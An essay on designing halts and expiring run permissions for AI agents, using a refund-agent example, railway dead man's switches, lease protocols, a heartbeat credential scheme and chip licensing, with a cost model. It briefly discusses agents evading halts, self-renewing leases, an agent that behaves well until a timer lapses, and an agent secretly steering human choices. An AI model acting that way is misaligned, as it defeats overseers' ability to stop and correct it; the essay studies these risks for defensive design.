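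The FAA had little evidence when it grounded the 737 MAX, and it set no end date. It did the same with Boeing's 787 in January 2013 after two incidents with lithium-ion batteries. Perez points out that the 787s could fly again once operators had modified the battery system by an approved method, and that neither grounding depended on a completed accident investigation. A court would rarely give one side an open-ended order on so little evidence, but in most lawsuits an order that lapses too early doesn't put lives at risk.

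### What changes when software is on the other side

Emergency court orders expire to protect someone with rights, who may have done nothing wrong and hasn't yet had a chance to say so. That describes the shop and the customers waiting for refunds, but not the refund agent. An expiry date therefore makes more sense on an outsider's order against the shop than on the shop's own halt of its agent. If the shop halts the agent by mistake, it can restart it without asking a judge.

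Courts also assume that the people they restrain will mostly obey. The threat of contempt gives them a reason to, and other legal deterrents can remain after an order expires. When the order against the drivers' union lapsed, the union knew the employers could still sue for breach of contract. An AI agent doesn't pay fines, and Perez warns that a capable one could get around an attempt to stop it. If the halt is the only thing keeping the agent from the payment service, the agent can use the service again as soon as the halt ends.

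A lawsuit also has two sides with opposite interests, which a paused program lacks. One side wants the order to continue and the other wants it to end, so usually somebody is tracking the expiration date. Even with lawyers, the employers in *Granny Goose* missed theirs. At the shop, there may be nobody who wants the halt enough to renew it or objects to it enough to ask for a review.

The shop could still require more proof the longer the agent stays off, as courts do with their orders. The worker could pause the agent on Friday without any proof. By Monday noon, the manager would have to justify keeping it off by writing down what went wrong or what nobody yet understands. After a month, someone who had no part in the first two decisions would review the evidence and hear from the staff who want the agent back. Although a missed step ends a court order, at the shop the agent would stay off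 and the missed step would be reported to the owner.

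## What changes if the permission to run expires instead of the halt?

When a halt lasts until someone lifts it, forgetting to lift it keeps the refund agent off, but only if somebody halted it first. Under a lease, where permission to run expires unless someone renews it, the agent also stops when nobody has noticed anything wrong. Suppose its permission to pay refunds runs out at closing time every day, and the manager renews it each morning. If the manager is ill or forgets, the agent stays off.

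The agent gains nothing by waiting, because waiting only uses up its remaining permission. If the manager forgets to renew it, the shop issues refunds late instead of twice. But a forgetful manager then has a reason to look for a way to renew without having to remember, a problem railways had long before software did.

### A pedal that a leg could hold down

On a train, a dead man's switch is traditionally a handle or pedal that the driver must keep pressed. If the driver collapses, they will probably let go, and the brakes then come on.

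On January 31, 2003, a passenger train south of Waterfall, near Sydney, took a curve with a 60 km/h limit at about 117 km/h and overturned. The driver and six passengers died. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* concluded that a medical condition had very probably incapacitated the driver just after the last station, with the controls at full power. The dead man's pedal passed its tests after the crash, but the driver weighed about 118 kg, and in simulator tests the legs of a person that heavy could hold it in position without effort.

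An instructor had reported this in November 1988, the year the trains entered service. The manufacturer first replied that it couldn't reproduce the problem, then that the problem could happen in theory with a driver over 115 kg. Letters and studies went on for years, but nobody made the pedal safer. The pedal also took much less force to hold than to engage. On the trains that investigators measured, engaging it took 84 to 96 newtons, and it stayed engaged until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons.

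Healthy drivers also defeated the pedal, some by wedging the stick of a signal flag between it and the desk. Investigators found wear marks consistent with this in the crashed train's rear cab and in all 29 other cars they sampled, though maintenance staff may have made some of the marks. Drivers had complained of something like repetitive strain injury from the controls, which may be one reason they looked for another way to hold the pedal.

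A pedal shows only that something is pressing on it, so vigilance devices require the driver to act from time to time. If the driver does nothing for a set period, a light comes on, then a buzzer sounds, and then the brakes apply. In a common European version, the driver holds a pedal down but must release it briefly every 30 seconds, so wedging it down with a flagstick doesn't work.

A study for the Waterfall inquiry concluded that a vigilance device would have prevented the crash, but the investigators didn't consider it a complete replacement for the pedal. Only the more advanced devices finish their cycle in under a minute, and a train can get into danger in less time than that.

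### Watchdogs and leases

Computers that run unattended often have a watchdog timer, a counter that restarts the machine when it reaches zero. Working software keeps returning the counter to its starting value, so the counter reaches zero only if the software freezes.

A watchdog restarts the computer immediately, which clears a temporary fault but lets a lasting one recur. In July 1997, a task on NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander kept missing an internal deadline, and a timing check reset the computer each time, cutting short the day's work. The resets stopped only after engineers reproduced the bug on Earth and sent the lander a fix.

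Leases were designed for a different problem, in which a computer holds a right and then can't be reached. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract that gives "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". In the paper's system, workstations keep copies of files from a central server. A workstation with a 10-second lease can read its copy during that time without checking with the server, because the server won't change the file without the workstation's approval until the lease runs out. If the workstation has crashed, the server waits for the lease to run out and then changes the file, without having to reach the workstation.

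Gray and Cheriton estimated that 10-second leases put only about 4.5% more traffic on the server than leases that never expired. They also found two weaknesses that matter for agents. If the server's clock runs fast or the workstation's runs slow, the workstation may keep using a lease after it has expired on the server. And a workstation that renews leases in advance will keep renewing them on files nobody is using.

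In most such systems the holder renews its own lease, as the software-design guide *Lease* (2023) recommends. That is fine for a workstation, whose renewal only has to show that it is still connected. But a refund agent could keep renewing its lease while paying everybody twice, because being connected doesn't show that it is working correctly.

### One heartbeat for a team of agents

Suppose the shop's agent becomes a coordinator that hands the work to five subagents. Each subagent gets an access token under OAuth 2.0, a common authorization standard, and these tokens typically last 15 to 60 minutes. If someone halts the coordinator, the subagents can keep paying refunds until their tokens expire.

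Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes a protocol that closes most of that gap. It works like this:

1. The coordinator creates a key for each subagent, along with a credential that ties the subagent to the coordinator's own heartbeat key. The payment service stores the public half of that heartbeat key, which lets it check the coordinator's signature.
2. Every few seconds the coordinator signs a heartbeat, a short message containing the number of the current time period, and sends it to the subagents.
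3. When a subagent wants to make a payment, the service sends it a random number. The subagent signs that number together with the latest heartbeat.
4. The service checks the heartbeat's age on its own clock, then the coordinator's signature, the tie between the two agents and the subagent's signature. It refuses the payment if any check fails.
5. To stop the team, someone stops the coordinator. No more heartbeats come, and the old ones soon become too old to use.

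The service doesn't have to contact anyone to make these checks, so a subagent can't keep its access by staying out of reach. In a longer chain, halting an agent also cuts off everything below it.

Deochake proves a limit on how long a cut-off subagent can keep acting:

W_z ≤ W_max + Δ_h + ε

W_z is the longest a subagent can keep getting requests accepted after its parent stops. W_max is the maximum age of a heartbeat that the service accepts, Δ_h is the time between heartbeats, and ε is the most that the two clocks can differ. If W_max is 30 seconds, Δ_h is 10 seconds and ε is 1 second, then W_z is 41 seconds.

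Suppose the coordinator sends a heartbeat at 6:00:00 p.m. and the worker halts the coordinator a moment later. The service counts the heartbeat's age in whole 10-second periods and accepts up to three. It still accepts a payment at 6:00:39, but refuses from 6:00:40, when the heartbeat is four periods old. If the service's clock is a second slow, the refusal comes at 6:00:41. Five subagents that each pay a refund every 10 seconds could make about 20 more payments in that time. With fresh one-hour tokens, they could make 1,800 before the tokens expired.

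Deochake's tests came out close to the theory:

| Test | Time until the service refused everything | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat every 10 seconds | 39.2 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Heartbeat every 2 seconds | 7.8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Three levels of agents | 8.16 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 49 agents on four levels | 16.0 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Five agents running GPT-4o-mini | 11.9 seconds | 20 seconds |

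The three-level test ran slightly over its limit, although Deochake counts it as a pass and describes the measurements as within the limit. In the last test, the five agents made 48 tool calls before the service blocked them. With OAuth tokens, they made 175 in about 45 seconds and could have continued for the rest of the hour.

In another test, an agent had instructions to ignore authentication errors and keep working. When the only defence was a filter inside the agent's own software, the agent made 20 calls after the halt. With heartbeats, it attempted 10 calls, and the service refused them all.

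The main result is a 90-fold reduction in the time a cut-off agent can act, from 3,600 seconds to 40. This slightly overstates the protocol's advantage because it assumes a token with a full hour left. Compared with five-minute certificates, the reduction would be 7.5-fold. A 40-second token would impose the same limit, but somebody would have to keep issuing new ones to every agent, whereas one heartbeat renews permission for the whole team.

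These tests all ran on a single Apple M2 workstation, with simulated network delays and a small, older model. Deochake hasn't tested the protocol across real data centres or machine-checked the proofs. Someone who stole a copy of the coordinator's heartbeat key could keep signing heartbeats after the halt, so Deochake wants the key kept in protected hardware.

The protocol also doesn't detect faults. The 41 seconds begin when someone halts the coordinator, which at the shop may be hours after the first double payment. Until then, a program sends heartbeats every 10 seconds whether or not anyone is watching. If the coordinator itself has the bug, its heartbeats let the subagents keep making payments.

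### Chips that need a licence to run

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes giving AI chips operating licences that expire. A security module on each chip would stop the chip from working without an up-to-date key from the manufacturer or a regulator. Some commercial hardware already uses similar licences, but the module would need strengthening against tampering by an owner with money, time and physical access.

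*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes how such a chip could work. It would contain thousands of small circuits, each with a usage allowance that starts at zero when the power comes on. A circuit generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can use it twice. The licence raises the circuit's allowance, and each operation lowers it by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops doing its part of the chip's work. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip around them. 10,000 of these circuits would take up less than 1% of a large AI chip.

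Petrie uses a dead man's switch because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. A chip that depends on licences doesn't need that signal.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) instead puts the checks in a separate processor, protected by a tamper-resistant enclosure. A cheaper version uses firmware, the software built into the chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) estimated that existing chips with certain security features could support licences this way within a year. Someone who could open up the hardware would defeat this version more easily.

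As of late 2026, this is still a proposal. Current chips don't have such licences, and nobody can add them later unless the chip already has suitable firmware, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). CNAS estimated in January 2024 that the security work would take leading firms between 18 months and four years. Replacing old chips with new ones would then take years more.

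Congress is considering a weaker measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require ways to check where exported AI chips are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. In November it was one of three chip measures that might be added to the annual defence bill, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026).

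The semiconductor industry's association has called the tracking requirement "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said that staff at the chip maker Nvidia had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

A chip in the wrong country could keep running while officials argued about it, so a location check alone is not a lease. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests requiring new chips to prove their location in order to function at all, which would turn the check into a lease. A chip licence is still much too broad for the shop, because the chips that run its model serve many other customers, who would all lose service when the refund agent stopped.

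### Renewals that show nothing

After forgetting to renew the lease three mornings in a row, the shop's manager writes a short script that renews it at eight o'clock every day. Like the flagstick, the script defeats the safeguard. The agent now has permission to run indefinitely, although the screen still shows that its permission expires tonight.

Some expiring permissions are meant to be renewed automatically. Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that many websites need for secure connections, made them last 90 days partly to push website owners to automate renewal. A program can handle the renewal as well as a person can because it only has to check that the applicant controls the site's address, not that the site is honest.

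So a script is fine if it checks what the shop wants to know. If it only presses the button, the shop could borrow from the vigilance device and require an answer that changes, such as the reason for yesterday's largest refund. The manager could automate that too, with more effort. Asking less often would probably help more, because an hourly lease would encourage workarounds, as the five-day limit on drug orders seems to have done.

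An expiring permission offers less protection if the agent sends its own heartbeat to renew it. Tenxyte, a software package for controlling what agents can access, has a "dead man's switch" that suspends an agent's token if the agent fails to check in on time, for example every 300 seconds. According to its documentation, this cuts off access if the program running the agent crashes "or is compromised". It should work for a crash, but an attacker who has taken over the program can keep checking in.

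The tool that restarts an agent after a crash can cause the same problem. If the tool also requests a new lease at each restart, an agent that crashes every ten minutes has its permission to run extended every ten minutes. The remedy for both problems is to keep the power to renew out of reach of the agent and its restart tool.

### One outage, every agent

A lease can also lapse because somebody forgot to renew it or because the renewal couldn't get through. On December 6, 2018, a certificate expired in Ericsson software used by the British mobile network O2, and about 32 million customers lost mobile data for most of a day. The equipment was otherwise working.

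Heartbeats make the margin much smaller. At Deochake's recommended settings, a healthy team of agents freezes after about 40 seconds without receiving one. Occasional losses matter less, because an agent freezes only after missing several heartbeats in a row. In a simulation where the network lost 10% of heartbeats, the service wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. Sending each heartbeat by two routes, or sending a few in advance, cut that to 0.01%.

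A longer lease lets agents keep working through an outage, but it also lets them run longer after a halt. If the shop wants its five subagents to work through a ten-minute outage, they need about ten minutes of permission left when it starts. They could then make 300 payments after a halt instead of 20. Petrie suggests chip licences that last for days, with satellite links or even couriers as a backup. A chip that loses power would need a new licence anyway, because its allowance resets to zero. If someone destroyed every copy of the authority's signing keys, the chips would be permanently disabled, so Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places.

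It helps if a lapse blocks only the risky part of the work. The shop could give its agent a long lease for reading complaints and a short one for paying refunds. During a large outage of Amazon's cloud service in October 2025, leases between its management system and its physical servers gradually ran out. Customers' running machines weren't affected by the lapses, because the leases covered only changes such as starting a new machine. Afterwards, though, so many servers needed new leases at once that the leases timed out again before the system could finish the work, and engineers had to step in.

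### Stopping halfway

On November 6, 1972, a fire broke out in the dining car of a Japanese night express inside the Hokuriku Tunnel, which is almost 14 km long. The crew stopped the train, as the rules required, and 30 people died, mostly from the smoke. The railway later changed its rules to require a burning train to keep going until it left the tunnel.

A lease can also expire partway through a task. Suppose the refund agent pays a customer at 5:59:59 p.m. and its lease ends at 6:00, before it has recorded the payment. When the agent resumes, the records still show the refund as unpaid, so it pays again, and the lease has caused the error the shop is worried about.

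The shop can avoid this by recording each refund before the payment and giving it a unique reference number, so that the payment service rejects a second request with the same number. It can also have the agent stop taking new complaints at 5:45, then cut off its access to payments at 6:00. Deochake's protocol similarly sends subagents a special final heartbeat to shut them down in an orderly way, and the ordinary expiry stops them if that message doesn't arrive.

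Other agents are harder to stop safely. The EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system can come "to a halt in a safe state", but Perez points out that such rules rarely specify what counts as a safe state. An agent that controls a chemical plant might need an hour of careful steps to reach one. When that agent's lease lapses, the shutdown sequence should start, and something other than the agent should be able to finish it.

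### Who should renew, and on what evidence?

A renewal is only as informative as the person or program that gives it.

| Who renews | What a renewal shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its program is running | Any fault that leaves it running |
| The tool that restarts it | The tool is running | The reason for the last crash |
| A coordinating agent | The coordinator is running | The coordinator's own faults |
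| A separate program that compares payments | It has found no duplicates | Faults that nobody wrote a check for |
| The manager | Somebody looked, or at least clicked | Anything that isn't on the screen |

Suppose one refund in 20 goes out twice. A manager who checks 10 random refunds each morning has a 40% chance of finding a duplicate on the first day (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and a 92% chance within five days. A program that compares every payment would find the first duplicate within seconds. It would miss a refund sent to the wrong person, but the manager might notice that. The shop should probably use both, with the program able to withhold renewal at any time and the manager reading the program's results once a day.

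The evidence should also cover the whole period since the last renewal. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill's inspections are "periodic", so a smuggler who knew the date could move things before the inspector arrived. Rehman admits to having no legal experience, but the point is sound and also applies to an agent that can find out when its renewal is due. If the manager only ever checks the hour before closing, the agent may work differently in that hour than it usually does.

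OpenAI's rule for its own alarms is close to a lease. When a monitor flags an agent, the staff on duty must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Staff must therefore pause the agent if they are still unsure, which is the right default. But a person still has to impose the pause, so the agent could keep running if everybody sleeps through the alert. OpenAI's stated goal is to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

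### After a lease lapses

In Deochake's protocol, an agent that has lost its access regains it as soon as it receives a fresh heartbeat. This is convenient after a network failure. In one test, the service resumed immediately after five seconds of total loss.

Letting the agent resume whenever heartbeats return is dangerous after a deliberate halt. The heartbeats stop whether someone halted the coordinator or a cable failed, and the payment service will accept new ones in both cases. If the shop worker stops the agent on Friday by letting its lease run out, it will stay stopped over the weekend, but the manager may renew the lease on Monday out of habit, and the double payments will start again.

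A deliberate halt also has to block renewal of the permission to run, much as a worker's lock keeps a machine off. Tenxyte's documentation partly separates a deliberate halt from a lapse in permission. It describes revocation as permanent and a missed heartbeat as a suspension, but it gives no procedure for lifting a suspension.

The shop could use a different rule for each cause of a lapse. If the manager was late to renew the lease, renewing it is enough once someone has checked for half-finished refunds. If the program that compares payments withheld the renewal, the agent should get only a conditional release. If nobody knows why the lease lapsed, the manager should assume there was a fault, because checking one night's payments costs less than making them twice.

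## How do the costs of timed and indefinite halts compare?

The shop loses money every hour the refund agent stays off, and it also loses money if the agent restarts with the bug still in place. A small model can express both costs in dollars. The model and any of its figures without a named source are the author's own.

### One forgotten halt

A stopped agent costs the shop c dollars an hour in staff time and lost customers. Everyone forgets the halt with probability f. Otherwise, someone reviews the halt after R hours and fixes any fault before the agent restarts.

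A forgotten indefinite halt lasts H hours, until somebody happens to find it and deals with the fault. A timed halt ends after T hours, where T is at least R and less than H. With chance p the fault is still there, and it costs the shop L dollars before someone stops the agent again. The average cost of a halt is then:

Indefinite: c[(1 − f)R + fH]

Timed: c[(1 − f)R + fT] + fpL

The timer makes no difference when someone remembers the halt, so that part is the same in both lines. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves f[c(H − T) − pL]. The timer is better only when c(H − T) is greater than pL, that is, when the hours it saves are worth more than the damage it risks.

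The chance of forgetting a halt doesn't affect whether a timed or an indefinite halt costs less. An organization that forgets one halt in five should make the same choice as one that forgets one in a thousand, though the first has more money at stake.

Suppose a halt costs c = $200 an hour, an indefinite halt lasts H = 720 hours (30 days), and a timed halt expires after T = 24 hours. The timed halt saves 696 hours, worth $139,200. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance the bug is still there when the timed halt expires. The timed halt is then much cheaper overall if the bug would cause $100,000 in damage (an expected $30,000), but more expensive if it would cause $1,000,000 (an expected $300,000). The two designs cost the same if the bug would cause $464,000 in damage.

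Nearly all of the timer's advantage comes from H. If somebody found the forgotten halt after three days instead of thirty, the timer would save only $9,600, which would not justify a 30% chance of losing $100,000.

The cost of a timed halt also depends on when the timer runs out. A 24-hour halt that starts at 6 p.m. on Friday ends 39 hours before the staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday. If the bug wastes $2,500 an hour, L is $97,500 and a forgotten halt costs $34,050 on average. Setting the timer for 9 a.m. on Monday adds $7,800 in stoppage costs, but if the staff then notice the double payments within an hour, L falls to $2,500 and the average cost falls to $13,350.

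### What an hour off costs

Surveys of large companies estimate that an hour's stoppage costs far more than $200. Splunk's *The Hidden Costs of Downtime* (2026) estimates that downtime costs the Global 2000, a list of very large companies, over $900,000 an hour. New Relic (2025) surveyed more than 1,700 technology staff and found that high-impact outages cost a median of $2 million an hour. Both companies sell software for monitoring computer systems, so they benefit from large figures, and a serious outage at a big company is a much bigger event than one halted agent. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Analysis shows power outages cost US electricity customers billions* found that power cuts cost commercial and industrial customers $6,031 on average in 2024.

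With c at $900,000 an hour, the formula would favour the timer unless the expected damage exceeded $626 million. That result is meaningless, because the halts people forget are mostly cheap, and someone would deal with one this expensive long before a 24-hour timer ran out.

The hourly harm from a halt also changes as the halt continues. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 66% of the deployed agents in a survey could take minutes or longer to respond, and that some process requests in overnight batches. Halting an overnight agent from nine to five does almost no harm. For the refund agent, the hourly harm probably starts low, since few customers mind waiting an extra hour, and rises as complaints increase.

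Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026) offers a rough guide to the size of L. In its survey of data-centre operators, 57% said their latest major outage cost more than $100,000, and one in five said theirs cost more than $1 million. These figures are for outages rather than wrong payments, but they suggest that both values of L in the example are realistic for a larger business. A small shop could probably lose $1 million only if the agent did something worse than pay refunds twice, such as leak customers' bank details.

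Of these numbers, p is the hardest to find. *How to tackle agentic drift and build trust at scale* (Amla, 2026) mentions a real customer-service agent that began approving refunds against company policy. Waiting a day would not fix a fault like that, so p would be close to 1 and a timed halt would cost more than an indefinite one at any L above $139,200.

### A review date that calls someone

In a third design, which sets a review date, the timer calls a second person after T hours and the agent stays stopped. If that person deals with the halt E hours later, a forgotten halt costs c(T + E), compared with cT + pL under a plain timer. The review date therefore costs less whenever cE is less than pL.

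That test is easy to pass. With L at $100,000, the second person could take up to 150 hours, more than six days, and the shop would still do better than with the timer. With L at $1,000,000, they could take two months. In hospitals, prompting people has helped them end interventions they had lost track of.

People who are on call answer quickly. *What does good incident management look like?*, an analysis of over 100,000 incidents by the software company incident.io, found that a person usually sends the first message four to five minutes after an alert. Overnight it takes nearly twice as long. The companies studied pay for software to organise their on-call staff, so a shop with one manager and one phone will be slower.

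Fixing a fault can also take much longer than answering the alert. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring the time to acknowledgment separately from the time to "competent control", and counting what the agent does in between. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes an OpenAI incident in which a person began reviewing an agent's behaviour three minutes after a monitor flagged it, but the agent kept running for another 2.5 hours. If the refund agent is already stopped, the same delay costs $500.

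Repairing the agent takes more time. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 severe incidents in AI services at Microsoft. Monitoring detected about 74% of them automatically, but detection didn't resolve them. About 28% of the incidents needed an urgent code fix, and many others needed a different remedy, such as rerouting traffic or adding capacity. If the second person needs 48 hours in all to answer the alarm and fix the refund agent, the wait costs the shop $9,600, well under the $30,000 it could lose with the timer.

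Because the cost grows with every hour, the shop needs the average response time, which can be much longer than the median. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 43 developers' everyday work with coding agents. In the larger data set on the project's website (SyFI's *TraceLab*), the median wait for the user's next message is about 86 seconds, but the average is about 40 minutes. Waits of more than an hour make up roughly 90% of the idle time, and the longest lasted about 31 days. Nobody was paging these developers, so the data are a better guide to H than to E, but they suggest that a forgotten 30-day halt is rare but possible.

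The second person may not answer either. incident.io's benchmark is that the first person on call should miss fewer than 20% of alerts. Suppose the shop's alarm rings once, the second person misses it one time in five, and the halt then runs its full 30 days. A forgotten halt would cost $40,320 on average, more than the plain timer's $34,800 when L is $100,000. If the alarm rings again every day until somebody responds, the average drops to $15,600. So the alarm has to repeat, and after the first miss it should go to someone else, because a manager on holiday will miss it every day.

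A review date also depends on there being few halts. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and staff could read 50 cases a week, clearing them would take about two years. Reviewers would presumably speed up in an emergency, but a company that halts thousands of agents at once can't assume that someone will review each one the next day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study of reviewers who tire, found that sending them more cases can make the outcome worse. A company with that many halts needs to rank them by c and L before it starts calling people.

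### Expiry into reduced permissions

When the halt expires, the agent could also restart with reduced permissions. After 24 hours the refund agent would read complaints and draft decisions again, but the payment service would still reject its requests. A trial restart tests the agent with real payments, whereas reduced permissions remove the dangerous part of its work and can stay in force until someone reviews the fault.

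Suppose drafting saves the shop half the cost of the stoppage. A forgotten halt then costs $200 an hour for the first day and $100 an hour for the other 696 hours, or $74,400 in all. This total doesn't depend on L, as long as a bad draft can't do damage by itself.

The shop might prefer to let the agent pay refunds that a person has approved. How much that protects the shop depends on how often people approve things they shouldn't. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The people who had to approve every action still approved 40% of those seven. This slightly overstates their carelessness, since nearly everyone allowed a harmless-looking phone call to the airport. Without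 that call, the figure is 32%. The participants also had no real money at stake.

If the shop's staff let through 40% of the damage, the designs compare like this:

| What happens to a forgotten halt | Average cost if L = $100,000 | Average cost if L = $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite, found after 720 hours | $144,000 | $144,000 |
| Timed, full restart after 24 hours | $34,800 | $304,800 |
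| Review date after 24 hours, resolved 48 hours later | $14,400 | $14,400 |
| Expires after 24 hours into drafting only | $74,400 | $74,400 |
| Expires after 24 hours into payments with approval | $86,400 | $194,400 |

If nobody can be relied on to answer an alarm, drafting only is cheapest for the larger loss and the plain timer is cheapest for the smaller one. In both columns, allowing payments with approval costs more than drafting only, but the comparison slightly favors drafting only because it doesn't count the extra work that payments with approval would probably save the staff.

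Even so, people seem to like having the assistant ask. Some of Yan's participants set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and "never" for only 16. When the assistant later asked about actions that went too far, they approved two-thirds of them. A worker who sets up the refund agent's halt in a hurry on Friday may well choose "ask" too, so the shop should make "draft only" the default.

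### Where the model breaks

The model assumes that a reviewer always finds the fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of what was wrong. At the shop, a generic check would be seeing that the agent starts and pays a refund, while replaying Friday's refunds would give much better evidence.

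If reviewers miss a remaining fault four times in ten, the longest delay at which the review date is still better than the timer falls from 150 hours to 90 when L is $100,000. The same error rate raises the loss at which a timer and an indefinite halt break even from $464,000 to about $773,000, because waiting weeks for a review is worth less when the reviewer is more likely to miss a fault.

The reviewer also shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of what went wrong. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people picked, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent was secretly favouring.

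A timer may make people forget more halts, because a worker who knows that the agent will be back on Saturday has less reason to check it. The formula lets f drop out only if f is the same for both kinds of halt. Suppose that staff forget one halt in ten of either kind and review the rest after 12 hours. With L at $100,000, an indefinite halt costs $16,560 on average and a timed one $5,640. If the timer leads staff to forget 44% of timed halts, the average cost of a timed halt rises to $16,656, slightly more than that of an indefinite one. That would be a big change in behaviour, so at this L a timed halt is still cheaper if the timer makes staff only somewhat more forgetful.

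Some losses have no obvious limit. If the refund agent could lose $460 million, as Knight Capital did, the timer would be worthwhile only if the chance that the fault remained were below about 1 in 3,300, and nobody at the shop could estimate a chance that small. Averages are also a poor guide when one loss could bankrupt the business. At L = $450,000, the timer's average cost is slightly lower in the model, but using it would give a shop with $200,000 in the bank a 30% chance of bankruptcy.

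In the model, p also depends only on the bug, but it may depend on what the agent does. An agent with a goal of its own loses little by behaving well until a timer runs out, so a day without incidents under reduced permissions may be very weak evidence about p. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests did not distinguish production models from one that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. If the shop suspects that its agent has such a goal, it can't use good behaviour during the halt to lower its estimate of p, and a timer is hard to justify when L is large.

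### When stopping is the dangerous part

Suppose a hospital has an agent that orders its drugs, gloves and intravenous fluids. Somebody halts it at 6 p.m. on Friday after it orders ten times the needed amount of one drug. The shelves hold enough for 72 hours and deliveries take 48, so the halt does no harm at first. But if nobody has placed an order by 6 p.m. on Saturday, supplies will run out on Monday evening.

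A forgotten halt wouldn't last 30 days here, because nurses would notice the first empty shelf. But even if someone orders as soon as the supplies run out, the hospital could go 48 hours without them. At $50,000 an hour for cancelled operations, that would cost $2.4 million, not counting any harm to patients.

On these figures, with p at 0.3, a 24-hour timer would be better than an indefinite halt as long as the fault cost less than $8 million, because the agent would restart just in time to order. But the restarted agent might order too little of a drug instead of too much, so the timer would replace a certain shortage with a possible one that nobody is expecting.

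The hospital can avoid choosing between those two by keeping the agent off and having something simpler do the ordering, such as a program that reorders the last delivery from before the fault. That would waste some money and miss any sudden change in demand, but it would keep the shelves stocked while someone investigates. The alarm should ring on Saturday morning, early enough for a person to correct the order before the evening deadline.

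Reduced permissions may also suit the hospital better than the shop. Most of the hospital's orders resemble last month's, so the agent could return with permission to order within, say, 20% of the usual quantity of each item, and a person could handle the rest. The supplier's ordering system would have to enforce that limit.

Some equipment is expensive to stop even for a minute. *Gather or Act?* (2026) uses a simulated chemical plant to study when operators should act on a fault and when they should gather more evidence. The penalty is 100 points for an emergency shutdown and at most 10 points an hour for lost production, so one shutdown counts as much as ten hours of the worst production losses. The modellers chose those numbers, but brief shutdowns are expensive in real plants too.

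A loss like that has already happened by the time anyone thinks about release, so it should be counted in the decision to press the button. But if a timer restarts the plant with the fault still there, the operators have to shut it down again and lose another 100 points.

People also need to practice using the backup. If the hospital's staff haven't placed an order by hand for two years, they may need most of Saturday to find the suppliers' passwords and work out what is already on its way.
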